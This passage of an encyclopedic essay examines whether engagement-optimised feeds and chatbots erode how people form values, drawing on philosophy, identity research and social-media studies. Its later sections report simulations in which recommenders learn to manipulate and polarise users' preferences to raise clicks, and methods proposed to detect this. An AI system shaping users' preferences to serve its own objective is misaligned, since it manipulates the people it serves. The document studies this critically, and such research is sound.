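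Katsafanas agrees that people work towards new values but doubts that this takes a special kind of reason. He once hated running, though he liked the challenge and being outside. As running got easier, he noticed more to enjoy and came to love it. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and only the balance between them changed. He adds that people often have only a vague grasp of their goals, even when they argue with a friend. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, argues that her learners are strangely joyless, with intellectual respect for their pursuits but no desire to engage in them. Katsafanas also observes that these learners always have models to follow, and that none of them sets out to value something nobody else values.

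The philosopher L. A. Paul is more doubtful that people can rationally choose to change what they care about. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and, in doing so, changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. People cannot decide by comparing life with a child to life without one, because no description conveys what being a parent will be like and because the experience may change the preferences they would judge it by.

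Paul also imagines an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they are delighted, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want, so their delight is weak evidence that the change was worth choosing.

A few evenings of Bartók are not transformative in Paul's full sense, because the listener can stop. Giving up a job to study the cello would come closer. Paul has suggested that someone might rationally choose such a change because they want new preferences. Callard objects that this desire would be just as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child, so it cannot explain why anyone chooses one over the other. She looks for the reasons in the long process of becoming a parent rather than in a single moment of choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records another reply, that what others say about an experience can be enough for someone to choose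 it rationally. It treats whether these changes are sudden or gradual as an open research question.

### Identity as commitment and as a life story

Erik Erikson, the psychoanalyst who made the phrase "identity crisis" famous, thought that forming an identity was the main task of adolescence. By identity he meant a sense of being the same person over time, which other people also recognise. He thought young people need a "moratorium", a period for trying out roles before committing to one.

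James Marcia found a way to measure this. In a study published in 1966, he interviewed 86 male college students about their choice of occupation, their religion and their politics to learn whether each student had seriously explored alternatives and whether he had made a commitment. The answers place people in one of four groups.

| | Has made a commitment | Has not made a commitment |
|---|---|---|
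| Has explored, or is exploring | Achievement | Moratorium |
| Has not explored | Foreclosure | Diffusion |

Someone who takes up the cello because both parents play in an orchestra, and who never considered anything else, would be in Marcia's foreclosure group, though they may be perfectly happy. Later researchers distinguished exploring in breadth (comparing several options) from exploring in depth (examining a commitment one has already made). The cellist could still explore in depth. Marcia's groups describe where a person stands at the time of the interview, but explain less about why people move from one group to another.

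The American psychologist Dan McAdams argues that identity takes the form of a life story. People select and interpret events from their past and connect them to a future they imagine, which gives their lives some unity and purpose. The story usually begins to take shape in late adolescence, and people revise it throughout their lives. Someone who spent two years listening to Bartók might barely mention them, or might describe them as the time they stopped being afraid of difficult things. People work out their stories partly by telling them, so the stories depend partly on who listens and how they react.

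Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, give relationships an even larger role. They argue that people become who they are, and develop their preferences and interests, through parents, friends, teachers and colleagues, rather than entering relationships with a self already finished. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it presents no data of its own.

### Shared conditions and disagreements

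Four conditions recur in these accounts, though no single account lists them all:

- Exposure to things one does not yet want. The listener had to hear the quartet before having any wish to, and people in Marcia's studies could explore only alternatives they had come across.
- Effort. Dewey's learners find out what is worth wanting by acting, and Callard's work at it for years. Schiller and colleagues cite the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who thought that things stay meaningful to people only if they invest effort and emotion in them.
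- Response from other people. Parents shape what a child wants, mentors correct an aspirant, and for Erikson an identity also needs recognition from others.
- Commitment over time. Aspiration takes months or years, and a life story has to connect events that lie far apart.

People typically form values under these conditions, but not all of the conditions are strictly necessary. A child in a musical household may come to love Bartók without trying. Dewey thought people acquire most of their habits this way, as customs handed down by the group, and that many of these habits are sound. Frankfurt's test does not require any particular history. Christman's test rules out some histories, but a person could pass it with very little effort or help.

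The accounts also conflict over commitment. Frankfurt wants people to stand wholeheartedly behind their desires, and Marcia's term "achievement" suggests that exploration should lead to commitment. Dewey wants people to hold even their best-tested values provisionally. This disagreement affects how to judge a feed that keeps showing someone alternatives, because the feed could help them revise their values or prevent them from settling on any.

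Other people's responses can also do harm. A mentor who demands more of a listener is trying to help them hear the music, but a crowd that rewards them for sounding cultured is not. Taylor would say the listener is answerable to a standard that neither the mentor nor the crowd controls. The relational view of Schiller and colleagues makes that standard harder to separate from the people who taught it.

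Some researchers and philosophers argue that engagement optimisation removes these conditions. Researchers have studied whether it does in less detail than the separate question of what users report about their sense of self.

### Research on feeds and the sense of self

People used the internet to try out identities long before recommender systems became common. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, discusses Sherry Turkle's work on early online communities, where people experimented with several versions of themselves. Later research described users of the virtual world Second Life exploring gender through their avatars. Devices that track fitness or mood were supposed to reveal people's "true self" through data, but often left them anxious and self-critical.

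Recommender systems differ from avatars because the software, rather than the user, builds the profile. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, argues that these systems reduce a person's identity to a record of past behaviour, and that reinforcing old patterns may limit personal growth. Machidon raises this as a philosophical concern, and findings from interviews with users are more mixed.

For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Angela Lee and colleagues interviewed 24 TikTok users about whether they saw themselves in the app's For You feed. Many recognised several sides of themselves there and felt that the feed changed as they did. In a 2021 interview study, Nadia Karizat and colleagues found more suspicion among 15 American users. Some believed that TikTok suppressed videos by or about people like them, for example because of their race or body size, and liked or shared such videos to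 counteract this. The study did not test whether these beliefs were correct, but people who think a feed is judging who they are may change what they do even if they are wrong.

The same feed can both support and distort a person's identity. For a 2021 study, Ellen Simpson and Bryan Semaan interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users. The For You feed affirmed the users' identities and helped them work out who they were, but it also violated those identities, and the users developed ways of managing what it showed them.

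Many young people cannot find others like themselves at home or at school. For *Queer Identity Online* (2016), Jesse Fox and Rachel Ralston interviewed 33 LGBTQ people who had used social media to learn about their identities by watching others and trying things out themselves. In Marcia's terms, the internet gave them alternatives to explore that their surroundings lacked. A recommender system could help young people find others like themselves, especially if they do not yet know what to search for.

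These interviews show what using a feed can be like, but the samples are small and mostly made up of people who chose to keep using the platform. The interviews cannot show how common each experience is, or whether a feed changed someone's identity or only reflected a change already under way.

Researchers often use surveys to measure self-concept clarity, which is how clear, consistent and stable people feel their idea of themselves to be. In a study published in 2008, Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter surveyed 1,158 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 17. Those who experimented more with their identity online also talked online to a wider range of people, and adolescents who did so tended to be more socially competent. The researchers found that experimenting with identity online had no effect on how unified the adolescents' sense of self was.

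Markus Appel and colleagues reported a less favourable result in 2018. In two surveys, of 244 and 166 people, those who felt more attached to Facebook had lower self-concept clarity. In a third group of 101 people, surveyed repeatedly, stronger attachment to Facebook predicted a later fall in clarity, while low clarity did not predict later attachment. This order makes it less likely that people with low clarity were simply drawn to Facebook, but the group was small, and a third factor, such as loneliness or a move to a new city, could still explain the result.

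Differences in how people use social media may explain part of the disagreement. Hamide Avci and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of adolescents in 2024 and concluded that what young people do on social media is more closely related to their identity development than how much time they spend there. Adolescents who presented themselves honestly tended to have a clearer self-concept, while those who compared themselves with others tended to feel more distress about their identity. Most such research cannot separate the effects of a feed's ranking from those of everything else on a platform, including friends' comments and the user's own posts. An adolescent who feels less sure of who they are after a year on Instagram may be reacting to the algorithm, to other people on the platform, or to the normal changes of adolescence.

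## The argument, and when a change in values is a loss

Critics of engagement optimisation argue that it weakens the conditions under which people usually form values: exposure to things they do not yet want, effort, other people's responses, and commitment over time. The argument does not assume that users are addicted, deceived or unhappy. It has five premises:

1. Recommender systems and chatbots select what people see largely by predicted engagement or approval.
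2. What people repeatedly attend to and do shapes what they value and who they become.
3. The conditions for forming values tend to score badly on engagement and approval, at least at first.
4. The systems therefore weaken those conditions, and people use them so much that few alternatives make up the difference.
5. Measures of satisfaction cannot reveal the loss, because people judge how satisfied they are by the values they have ended up with.

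If all five are true, people could grow steadily more satisfied with their feeds and chatbots while getting worse at working out what they care about.

Different writers make different parts of this argument. Machidon argues that recommender systems put engagement before well-being, shape the preferences they appear to reflect, and now reach into most of digital life. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, introducing his book *Technofeudalism*, says Amazon's voice assistant Alexa "trains us to train it to dictate what we want" and then sells people what they now want. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Baumol's Sawdust* (2026) gives an economic account of why easy substitutes displace more demanding originals, and why customers may stop noticing the difference. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the worry to culture, which has so far stayed roughly in line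 with human preferences partly because it needed people to take part.

David J. Temple, a pseudonym used mainly by the writers Marc Gafni and Zak Stein, draws the most extreme version of the conclusion. In the introduction to *First Principles and First Values* (2024), Temple distinguishes the death of humanity, meaning extinction, from "the death of our humanity", in which people survive but technologies of social control trap them in "subhuman forms of life". In *Homo Amor Manifesto* (2025), Temple calls this "our default future". Temple's proposed remedy is a "universal grammar of value", which rests on the belief that value is built into the universe, down to subatomic particles that in some sense feel each other.

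The five premises don't depend on any of this metaphysics. Temple's fear is also partly about control, which Pattern and Process's overview of the book describes as a powerful few controlling everyone else through surveillance and bioengineering. The premises could all be true even if nobody had that kind of control.

### Objections to the premises

The claim about how systems select is the best documented of the five, but it fits feeds better than chatbots, whose training depends only partly on approval. Critics can reply that their argument requires only a strong influence, not an exclusive one. This reply works for feeds, but outsiders mostly cannot tell how strongly approval influences chatbots.

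Attention and habit surely affect what people value, but so do parents, friends, schools, work and temperament. People also choose media that suit the values they already have, so a keen cyclist's feed full of cycling is little evidence that the feed created the interest. Plenty of people watch cooking videos for years without taking up cooking. Machidon quotes a slogan attributed to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, "We become what we behold", but the slogan is not evidence that media change people's values.

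A better defence is that judgement needs practice. Machidon borrows the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling": people who let software choose for them may become less skilled at moral and intellectual judgement, just as automation led to a decline in manual crafts. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits similarly argues in Fortune (2023) that people are handing algorithms more of the judgements they constantly make, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. The comparison with crafts has limits, since someone who no longer picks the next video may have more attention left for picking a school. But people partly find out what they care about by choosing, and it is unclear that someone who gives up small choices will make large ones better. The argument from deskilling does not establish the size of the effect, which is an empirical question.

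Many people would say that critics romanticise difficulty. A child in a musical household may come to love music without trying, and Katsafanas came to love running as it got easier. Difficulty also keeps people out, for example when a teacher is snobbish. Feeds can lead people into demanding pursuits. The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* describes a hypothetical YouTube user, Gail, whose casual interest in archery grows through recommendations until Gail joins a local society and enters a tournament.

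The premise requires only that some things take time to become rewarding and that a system which predicts the next response undervalues them, even if difficulty is not good in itself. Suppose a listener gets 6 units of enjoyment from a pop song every time. A Bartók quartet gives 2 on the first hearing and one more on each later hearing, until it levels off at 9.

| Hearing | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
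|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the quartet, this hearing | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Quartet, total so far | 2 | 5 | 20 | 27 | 53 | 62 |
| Pop song, total so far | 6 | 12 | 30 | 36 | 54 | 60 |

Anyone who will listen at least ten times does better with the quartet, but a system that compares pieces only by the next hearing never plays it. A researcher on preference change, commenting on Nora Ammann's *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* (2023), says most recommenders work roughly this way, looking for the single item that the user is most likely to engage with right now. A 2021 essay republished by Local News Matters describes the danger as people's options being "constrained by their pasts".

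The premise could fail on the same numbers, because a system that looked ten hearings ahead would choose the quartet. It would need some reason to expect this listener to persist, and a system with a longer horizon might instead learn to make its users easier to please. Still, the conditions for forming values score badly on quick measures of engagement, not on every measure.

Competition can push developers towards the quick measures. *Baumol's Sawdust* describes a hypothetical therapist who charges $200 a session and competes with a new app that costs $10 a month. Good therapy sometimes means staying with uncomfortable feelings for a long time, and users who find that unpleasant may cancel. Even well-meaning developers then have reason to remove the discomfort, because rivals who do so can undercut them. The therapist keeps a few rich clients, charging them $300 and then $350 a session,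 while the app gets cheaper. The essay accepts that such apps could help millions of people who would otherwise get no therapy.

Even if a feed is a poor place to form values, it does harm only when it takes time from better places to form them. An hour of clips that replaces an hour of television does little harm. Many people still have families, teams and choirs, and some seek time away from their phones. *Baumol's Sawdust* mentions phone-free bars and restaurants in at least eleven American states, and an Offline Club that began in Amsterdam in 2021 and has spread to nineteen cities.

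The essay replies that such alternatives depend on other people turning up. When a few of a bar's regulars stay at home with a cheap substitute, the bar is emptier for everyone else, so more of them stay at home and the owner has to raise prices. People who want to leave the feed then have fewer alternatives. This is plausible, but the essay also cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who attributed about half of the decline in American civic life after 1965 to a more civic generation dying out, and about a quarter to electronic entertainment, meaning television. Feeds did not start the decline, and these figures cannot show how much feeds have added to it.

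The premise about satisfaction is the most open to abuse. If critics count users' unhappiness as proof of harm and their happiness as proof of deeper harm, nothing could count against the argument. Critics can avoid this only by saying in advance what evidence they would accept. They have ruled out people's own reports of satisfaction, but researchers could still test whether people who give up a feed for several months return to things they had dropped, or whether heavy users explore fewer alternatives than similar people who use it less. They could also ask both groups to explain why they care about the things they value. If careful studies kept finding no difference, critics would have to drop or narrow the argument.

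### A perfect satisfier with nothing to sell

Much criticism of feeds is criticism of the companies that run them. *Baumol's Sawdust* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, when asked whether the company's recommenders deliver anything of real value, said that they are "giving people what they want". Suppose that were exactly true and nobody made money from it. A charity gives everyone a free AI assistant that has no advertisements and gains nothing from longer use. The assistant never lies. It predicts without error what each person will enjoy and what they will approve of afterwards, and it gives them only that.

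Many familiar complaints disappear. For example, people no longer stay up until two in the morning watching videos and regret it, because the assistant would have foreseen the regret. Some writers still think a problem would remain. Stein (2024) holds in *The Personhood Conferral Problem* that the risk does not depend on the business model and applies equally to non-commercial education. The researcher who commented on Ammann's post thinks that even "completely benevolent firms" would struggle, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in people's values are acceptable. Ammann gives the example of an assistant that gets better at its job by narrowing its user's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because a user with narrower tastes is easier to please.

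The perfect satisfier would be good for someone who already wants to change. Once the listener has decided to try to love Bartók, it could play the quartet every night and point out what to listen for. But the listener had no such wish before the friend played the recording. The friend played it because they loved the quartet, without calculating that the listener would one day approve.

The perfect satisfier could play Bartók only because it foresaw that approval. But if it can foresee a love of Bartók, it can presumably also foresee a love of chess, gardening or Sufi poetry that the same person could equally acquire. It would have to choose which of these people the listener becomes, and it could not base that choice on satisfaction, because all of them would be satisfied.

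The assistant also cannot avoid the choice by refusing to influence anyone. In the post about Gail, an ideal recommender records Gail's interests before Gail has used YouTube and recommends only videos that match them. Three months later, Gail is obsessed with archery and has started to find the ukulele covers of video-game music irritating, so the record no longer matches Gail's interests.

Stein thinks something is missing for a different reason. On this view, to say something is to accept responsibility for it, which is why a shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and goes on selling owes people an explanation. A machine cannot owe anybody anything, so its praise or correction only resembles a teacher's. If that is right, even a perfect assistant could not give children the kind of response from others that they seem to need to form values.

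Stein worries most about children who come to prefer an AI nanny or tutor to any person, and suggests that a generation raised mainly by machines might no longer recognise itself as the same species as its ancestors. That suggestion goes far beyond what the argument supports. Children cannot hold a book responsible either, only its author, yet they have learned what to admire from books for centuries. Stein replies that novels and films do not trick people into treating them as persons, whereas developers design some chatbots to do so.

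Someone who believes that a good life consists of satisfied wants will see no loss in this, because by their definition the perfect satisfier succeeds. Taylor would answer that people who always get what they want may never learn to ask whether it is worth wanting. Experiments with feeds could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what makes a life go well.

### Ammann on legitimate and illegitimate change

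Every influence changes people a little, so critics need a way to tell an objectionable change from an ordinary one. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. The distinction depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new value is better than the old. A change is illegitimate to the extent that something stops people from directing and correcting it themselves.

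Ammann's examples are three people who come to love jazz. One is bored at a concert but suspects there is something to hear, and spends weeks listening attentively. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third gradually comes to love jazz through videos that a recommender keeps serving. Ammann finds the first change legitimate and the cult's illegitimate, and places the recommender's somewhere in between. The viewer could have stopped watching but never set out to love jazz, and the company chose the videos for its own reasons.

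AI systems can fail by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. A system that perfectly satisfied its users' existing tastes, and served only those, would prevent legitimate changes because it would never give users a reason to revise their values.

The test works poorly for people who give up control on purpose. Someone who enters a clinic to stop drinking may ask the staff not to let them leave for a month. They cannot correct course during that month, yet the change seems to be their own. Ammann could count the free decision to enter as part of the process, but cult members may also have gone to their first meeting freely. The difference is that the drinker knew roughly what the clinic would do and why.

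Others object to companies holding the power to shape what people want. The Ethics Centre's *We are turning into subscription slaves* complains that platforms have "arbitrary power to shape our preferences". In the republican tradition of political philosophy, power is arbitrary when those who hold it need not answer to the people under it. Users of X, for example, have no vote on how much a reply counts in ranking posts. On this view, a company with such power wrongs its users even if it uses that power kindly. This helps explain why people may resent a feed's influence even though they can close the app.

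### Wants that shrink to fit what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described people who stop wanting what they cannot have because it hurts to keep wanting it. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Elster contrasted them with the wants of people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended. The fox does not notice what has happened, so its contentment is poor evidence that it is better off without the grapes.

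*Baumol's Sawdust* applies this to dating apps. In one survey, 61% of Americans thought that couples who meet through an app do as well as couples who meet face to face. In another, almost nine in ten recent users said they were often disappointed by the people they came across. Couples who met online also report lower marital satisfaction, on average, than those who met through friends, church or school. The essay suggests that people who grew up swiping may not experience this as a loss, and may find reasons to prefer it.

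These figures do not fit the theory well. The first survey asked Americans in general and the second asked users, so the contented and the disappointed may be different people. Couples who meet online may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with the app. Above all, the disappointed users said in an ordinary survey that they were disappointed, so their wants had not shrunk.

Elster's idea of sour grapes also requires that people can't have what they stop wanting. It doesn't fit someone who watches clips every evening but could still go to the library. It fits better where an alternative has closed or become too expensive, such as a youth club that lost its members. Even then, it describes only people who remember the club and have talked themselves out of missing it. If feeds narrow what a fifteen-year-old who never went to a youth club comes to care about, the idea doesn't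 apply, because there was no earlier desire to shrink.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Another approach lets people judge for themselves which changes are losses. Ashton and Franklin sort likes and dislikes by whether people are glad to have them. The examples in the top row are invented.

| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Is glad of that | "Righteous pleasure": enjoying a grandmother's songs | "Righteous hatred": being unable to stand cruelty |
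| Wishes it were otherwise | "Guilty pleasure": enjoying a film one is ashamed of | "Guilty hatred": disliking exercise and regretting it |

People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because they are missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that learned only from this person's choices would avoid recommending mushrooms and leave them with a dislike they do not want. On this account, a system can wrong people by keeping them the same as well as by changing them.

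People also care about how they are changed. Ashton and Franklin think changing someone without permission can be manipulation even when that person sees exactly how it works.

They suggest that a recommender could ask users first. Just as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content, a recommender could tell users how a suggestion might change them. It could also ask users whether its inferences about them are right. Someone who watched several musicals from the 1970s could then say that this was a passing mood and not a new taste.

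This kind of consent requires somebody to know the effects beforehand. A film board can count the violent scenes in a film, but nobody could have told the listener what loving Bartók would be like. Asking for consent also helps least with young people, who may have few settled wishes about who to become.

### Education, advertising, conversion and therapy

Schools change children's values on purpose, and children cannot leave and seldom consent to what they are taught. A strict reading of Ammann's test makes compulsory schooling look illegitimate. Most people accept schooling because it leaves children better able to direct later changes in their values. A pupil who can read, for example, can find arguments against what the teacher says. This defence would not cover a school that taught one view and hid the others. This suggests that the freedom to change course matters over a whole life,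 and that people can reasonably lose some of it for a time to have more later.

An advertisement is much easier to escape than a school, and a single one does little. Elster's idea gives no reason to object to advertising, since advertisers usually try to enlarge people's wants. Ashton and Franklin's approach does better because it separates unwelcome advertisements from welcome ones. Few people want strangers to give them a craving for a car they cannot afford, but many are glad to hear that a bakery has opened nearby. Ammann worries about how far advertising reaches into private life through phones and television. The worry is reasonable because people can refuse one advertisement far more easily than all of them.

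The tests give conflicting results for religious conversion. Someone who reads, argues and prays for years, free to leave throughout, clearly passes Ammann's test. Sudden converts often say they did not direct the change, yet few people would call it illegitimate unless somebody had engineered it, for instance by keeping the convert isolated and short of sleep. Deliberate manipulation therefore seems to make a change illegitimate in a way that lack of control alone does not. Asking what the person wanted gives different answers at different times, because a firm atheist would have refused beforehand but is grateful afterwards as a believer, and there is no neutral time to ask.

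In therapy, clients ask to change, can stop, and usually know what the therapist is trying to do. But some therapy helps people to want less. A runner with a permanent knee injury may learn to care about something else, and from outside this looks like the fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The runner, however, knows what is happening, still thinks that running was worth loving, and would run again if the knee healed. Someone who now spends evenings with a feed instead of friends might be in the same position, or might have forgotten that the evenings with friends were any good, and could give the feed the same rating in either case.

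By these comparisons, a feed is closer to advertising than to a cult. Users can leave at any time, but they rarely foresee how it will change them, and they have little say over the people who set its ranking weights. Unlike a school, a feed has no duty to leave them better able to judge it. The objection is therefore real but usually mild for an adult with other sources of interest and company, and more serious for a child who has few.

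### Whether the argument is paternalistic

Telling contented people that they have lost something risks condescension. The premise that satisfaction cannot reveal the loss increases that risk, because it lets critics disregard the people they want to protect. Elster's idea carries the same risk. A couple who met on an app and are happy together have good reason to be annoyed if a philosopher tells them they have merely adapted.

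Critics can avoid some of this by judging what companies do instead of what users want. They can ask whether people who love short videos had a fair chance to love anything else, without looking down on their taste. They can also favour remedies that add alternatives over remedies that remove what people have. And they can accept the answer of someone who has tried the alternatives for long enough to get used to them and still prefers the feed. That person knows more about the matter than the critic does, and a critic who rejects even that answer is paternalistic in the ordinary, objectionable sense.

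Some paternalism would remain. Alternatives take money and attention, so somebody has to decide which ones to support. Adults also make many choices for children. Stein wants age limits for some kinds of AI and thinks companies selling humanlike chatbots for children should have to prove that the chatbots are safe. Hardly anyone objects in principle to protecting a six-year-old this way. Teenagers are a harder case because they are old enough to resent the protection but are still forming the values by which they would judge it.

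### Whether older ways were any better

Calling a change in values a loss implies a comparison with the past. Stein wants to protect "millennia-old processes of intergenerational transmission", but these included arranged marriages, inherited trades, forced conversions and caning in schools. Much of the commitment that critics admire came from people having no choice. A cobbler's son who became a cobbler without considering other trades had mentors, hard work and decades of practice, but Marcia would still have put him in the foreclosure group.

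Gentler institutions shut people out too. A reader commenting on *Baumol's Sawdust* mourns the places where friendship grew out of a shared purpose, such as the working men's club. Britain's main association of such clubs did not give women equal membership rights until 2007. On the internet, some of the LGBTQ people Fox and Ralston interviewed found ways of living that they could not find around them.

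Many of these older practices fail Ammann's test more clearly than a feed does, since village children could neither choose who influenced them nor get away. Critics of feeds can accept this, because the conditions they want to protect do not require coercion. The friend with the Bartók recording, for example, coerced nobody. But critics cannot measure the loss by counting how many people still hold their grandparents' values. Falling church attendance might mean that fewer people have thought about religion, or that more have thought about it and are free to stay at home, and neither attendance figures nor satisfaction surveys can show which.

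## How optimisation could shift, fix or simplify what people want

Ranking software could change what people want without anyone at the company intending it. It could lead them to want things that are easier to provide, keep them wanting things they would otherwise have outgrown, or replace a richer goal with a number to pursue. Computer scientists have simulated the first two effects, while the argument for the third comes from philosophy.

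### Russell's claim about predictable users

The best-known version of the worry about shifting preferences is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A feed can get more clicks by showing people what they like to click on, but Russell argued that it can do better by changing what they like, so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a feed could gain by making its users more extreme. Computing's *Social media* quotes Russell's BBC Reith Lectures, in which he describes the algorithm as learning to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its reward.

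Software can change what people want without understanding minds. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of gardening posts and 20% of political ones, but after seeing twenty political posts will click on 50% of them. Over a hundred posts, gardening would earn 30 clicks and politics would earn 44 (4 from the first twenty posts and 40 from the other eighty). A program that maximises clicks over the whole hundred would therefore choose politics, while one that maximises only the chance of the next click would always choose gardening.

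Russell's claim was about algorithms that maximise the probability of a click. On these invented numbers, changing people helps such an algorithm only if it also takes later clicks into account. The forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it.

Reinforcement learning can train software to take later clicks into account. The program tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over a whole sequence. Researchers at YouTube and Meta have applied this method to recommendation. X's published ranker instead scores each post separately by adding up the predicted responses to it.

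### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

A recommender judged on accuracy can improve by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training would favour the second route. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes.

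The researchers built a toy news service with several types of user and article. At each step, one user arrived, a small neural network chose the article for the top position, and the user clicked on something. The researchers then changed the users by two rules. Seeing an article on top always made that type of user more interested in its topic. Users who were interested in the top article also became more likely to return, while uninterested users became less likely to.

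The researchers had written drift into the rules, so users' interests changed whatever the network did. To find out whether some training methods would increase the drift, they compared ordinary training with a method that trains twenty networks side by side and regularly replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. The second method produced accurate recommenders sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those from the second method changed users more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training.

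Neither method directly rewarded a network for changing users, but copying the most accurate networks favoured any that had happened to make their own later predictions easier. Companies do something similar when they test two versions of a feed and keep the one that brings more people back. Such a test could favour a version that changes people's tastes, provided the change shows up before the test ends, and the engineers might never learn why it won.

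Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the networks between separate copies of the user population, so that no network would benefit from its own earlier effects on users. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to maximise total clicks across thirty political posts. For each post, it could choose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They represented each of five users by three probabilities of clicking, one for each type of source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others.

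They also assumed that showing partisan users a post from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this on experiments in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but greatly simplified the effect and did not try to match its real size.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, since it had no way to polarise them. It used the same strategies with users who had not appeared in its training.

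Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if at least one of its recommendations differs from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. The definition does not depend on what the software intends. It is much harder to apply outside a simulation, because no company can train a second recommender on people whose preferences are unaffected by recommendations.

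A crude rule did about as well as the trained recommender. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then used only the source with the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a mostly harmless alternative earned similar rewards. The result also suggests that a company might give up tampering without losing much engagement, at least if its users were as simple as these.

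Both simulations show that standard training methods can exploit an influence on people's preferences if one exists. The researchers chose the strength of that influence themselves, so the simulations don't measure how strong it is in real people.

### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

If a company could predict how a new recommender would change people, it could reject a bad one before anyone used it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make this prediction from records that platforms already keep of which items each user saw and which they chose.

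They train a neural network to infer a user's current preferences from that history, and check the inference against the user's next choice. They then connect the network to the new recommender. The recommender proposes a list, the network simulates the user's choice, and the process repeats with that choice added to the history. This forecasts the user's preferences some way into the future.

The researchers judge the forecast by comparing it with two outcomes that they consider fairly safe. In one, the user's starting preferences don't change. In the other, they change as they would if the user saw a random selection of items, which roughly approximates having no recommender. The researchers can then train a recommender on three equally weighted scores: how much its items engage users as they now are, how much the same items would have engaged them with their starting preferences, and how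 much with the preferences they would have developed under the random selection.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle. Drawing on a theory in economics, the researchers assumed that users gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users also chose less randomly and so were easier to engage. The researchers chose this setting so that shifting users' preferences would increase engagement.

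| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, starting preferences | Same items, preferences under random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks further ahead, with the two extra scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked further ahead engaged users most, but with items they would have found worthless at the start. Adding the two extra scores largely prevented this, but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies that rely on advertising would see it that way. The fall was smaller, about 14%, when they trained both recommenders on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users.

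The learned model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overrated the one without the extra scores, estimating its total over the three measures at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company could therefore rely on such a forecast more to compare two recommenders than to declare one safe.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their method could run on real records, but nobody could check its forecasts because real users' true preferences were unknown.

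The extra scores also penalise changes that people would welcome. If a good recommendation leads a listener to Bartók, their new preferences may be far from both the ones they started with and the ones they would have developed from a random selection. The researchers accept that their method is cautious in this way, and say they do not want a system that tries to keep preferences from changing.

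### Assistants that anchor people to earlier values

A system can keep people's preferences from developing by satisfying them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often creates preferences as well as expressing them. An assistant that keeps booking the kind of holiday someone has enjoyed before may therefore help preserve their taste for it.

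Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this for a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The model represents a user's values as a point V and the assistant's record of those values as a point M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions, and it moves as those conditions change. At each step:

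M moves towards V by a fraction λ of the distance between them

V moves towards M by a fraction α, and towards E by a fraction w

The assistant learns about the user at rate λ, but its record always lags behind the user. Through advice and conversation, it pulls the user back towards that record with strength α. The user also learns from experience at rate w. In the full model, friends and chance affect users' values too. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this is not the usual meaning of alignment and that α can be read as the assistant's influence.

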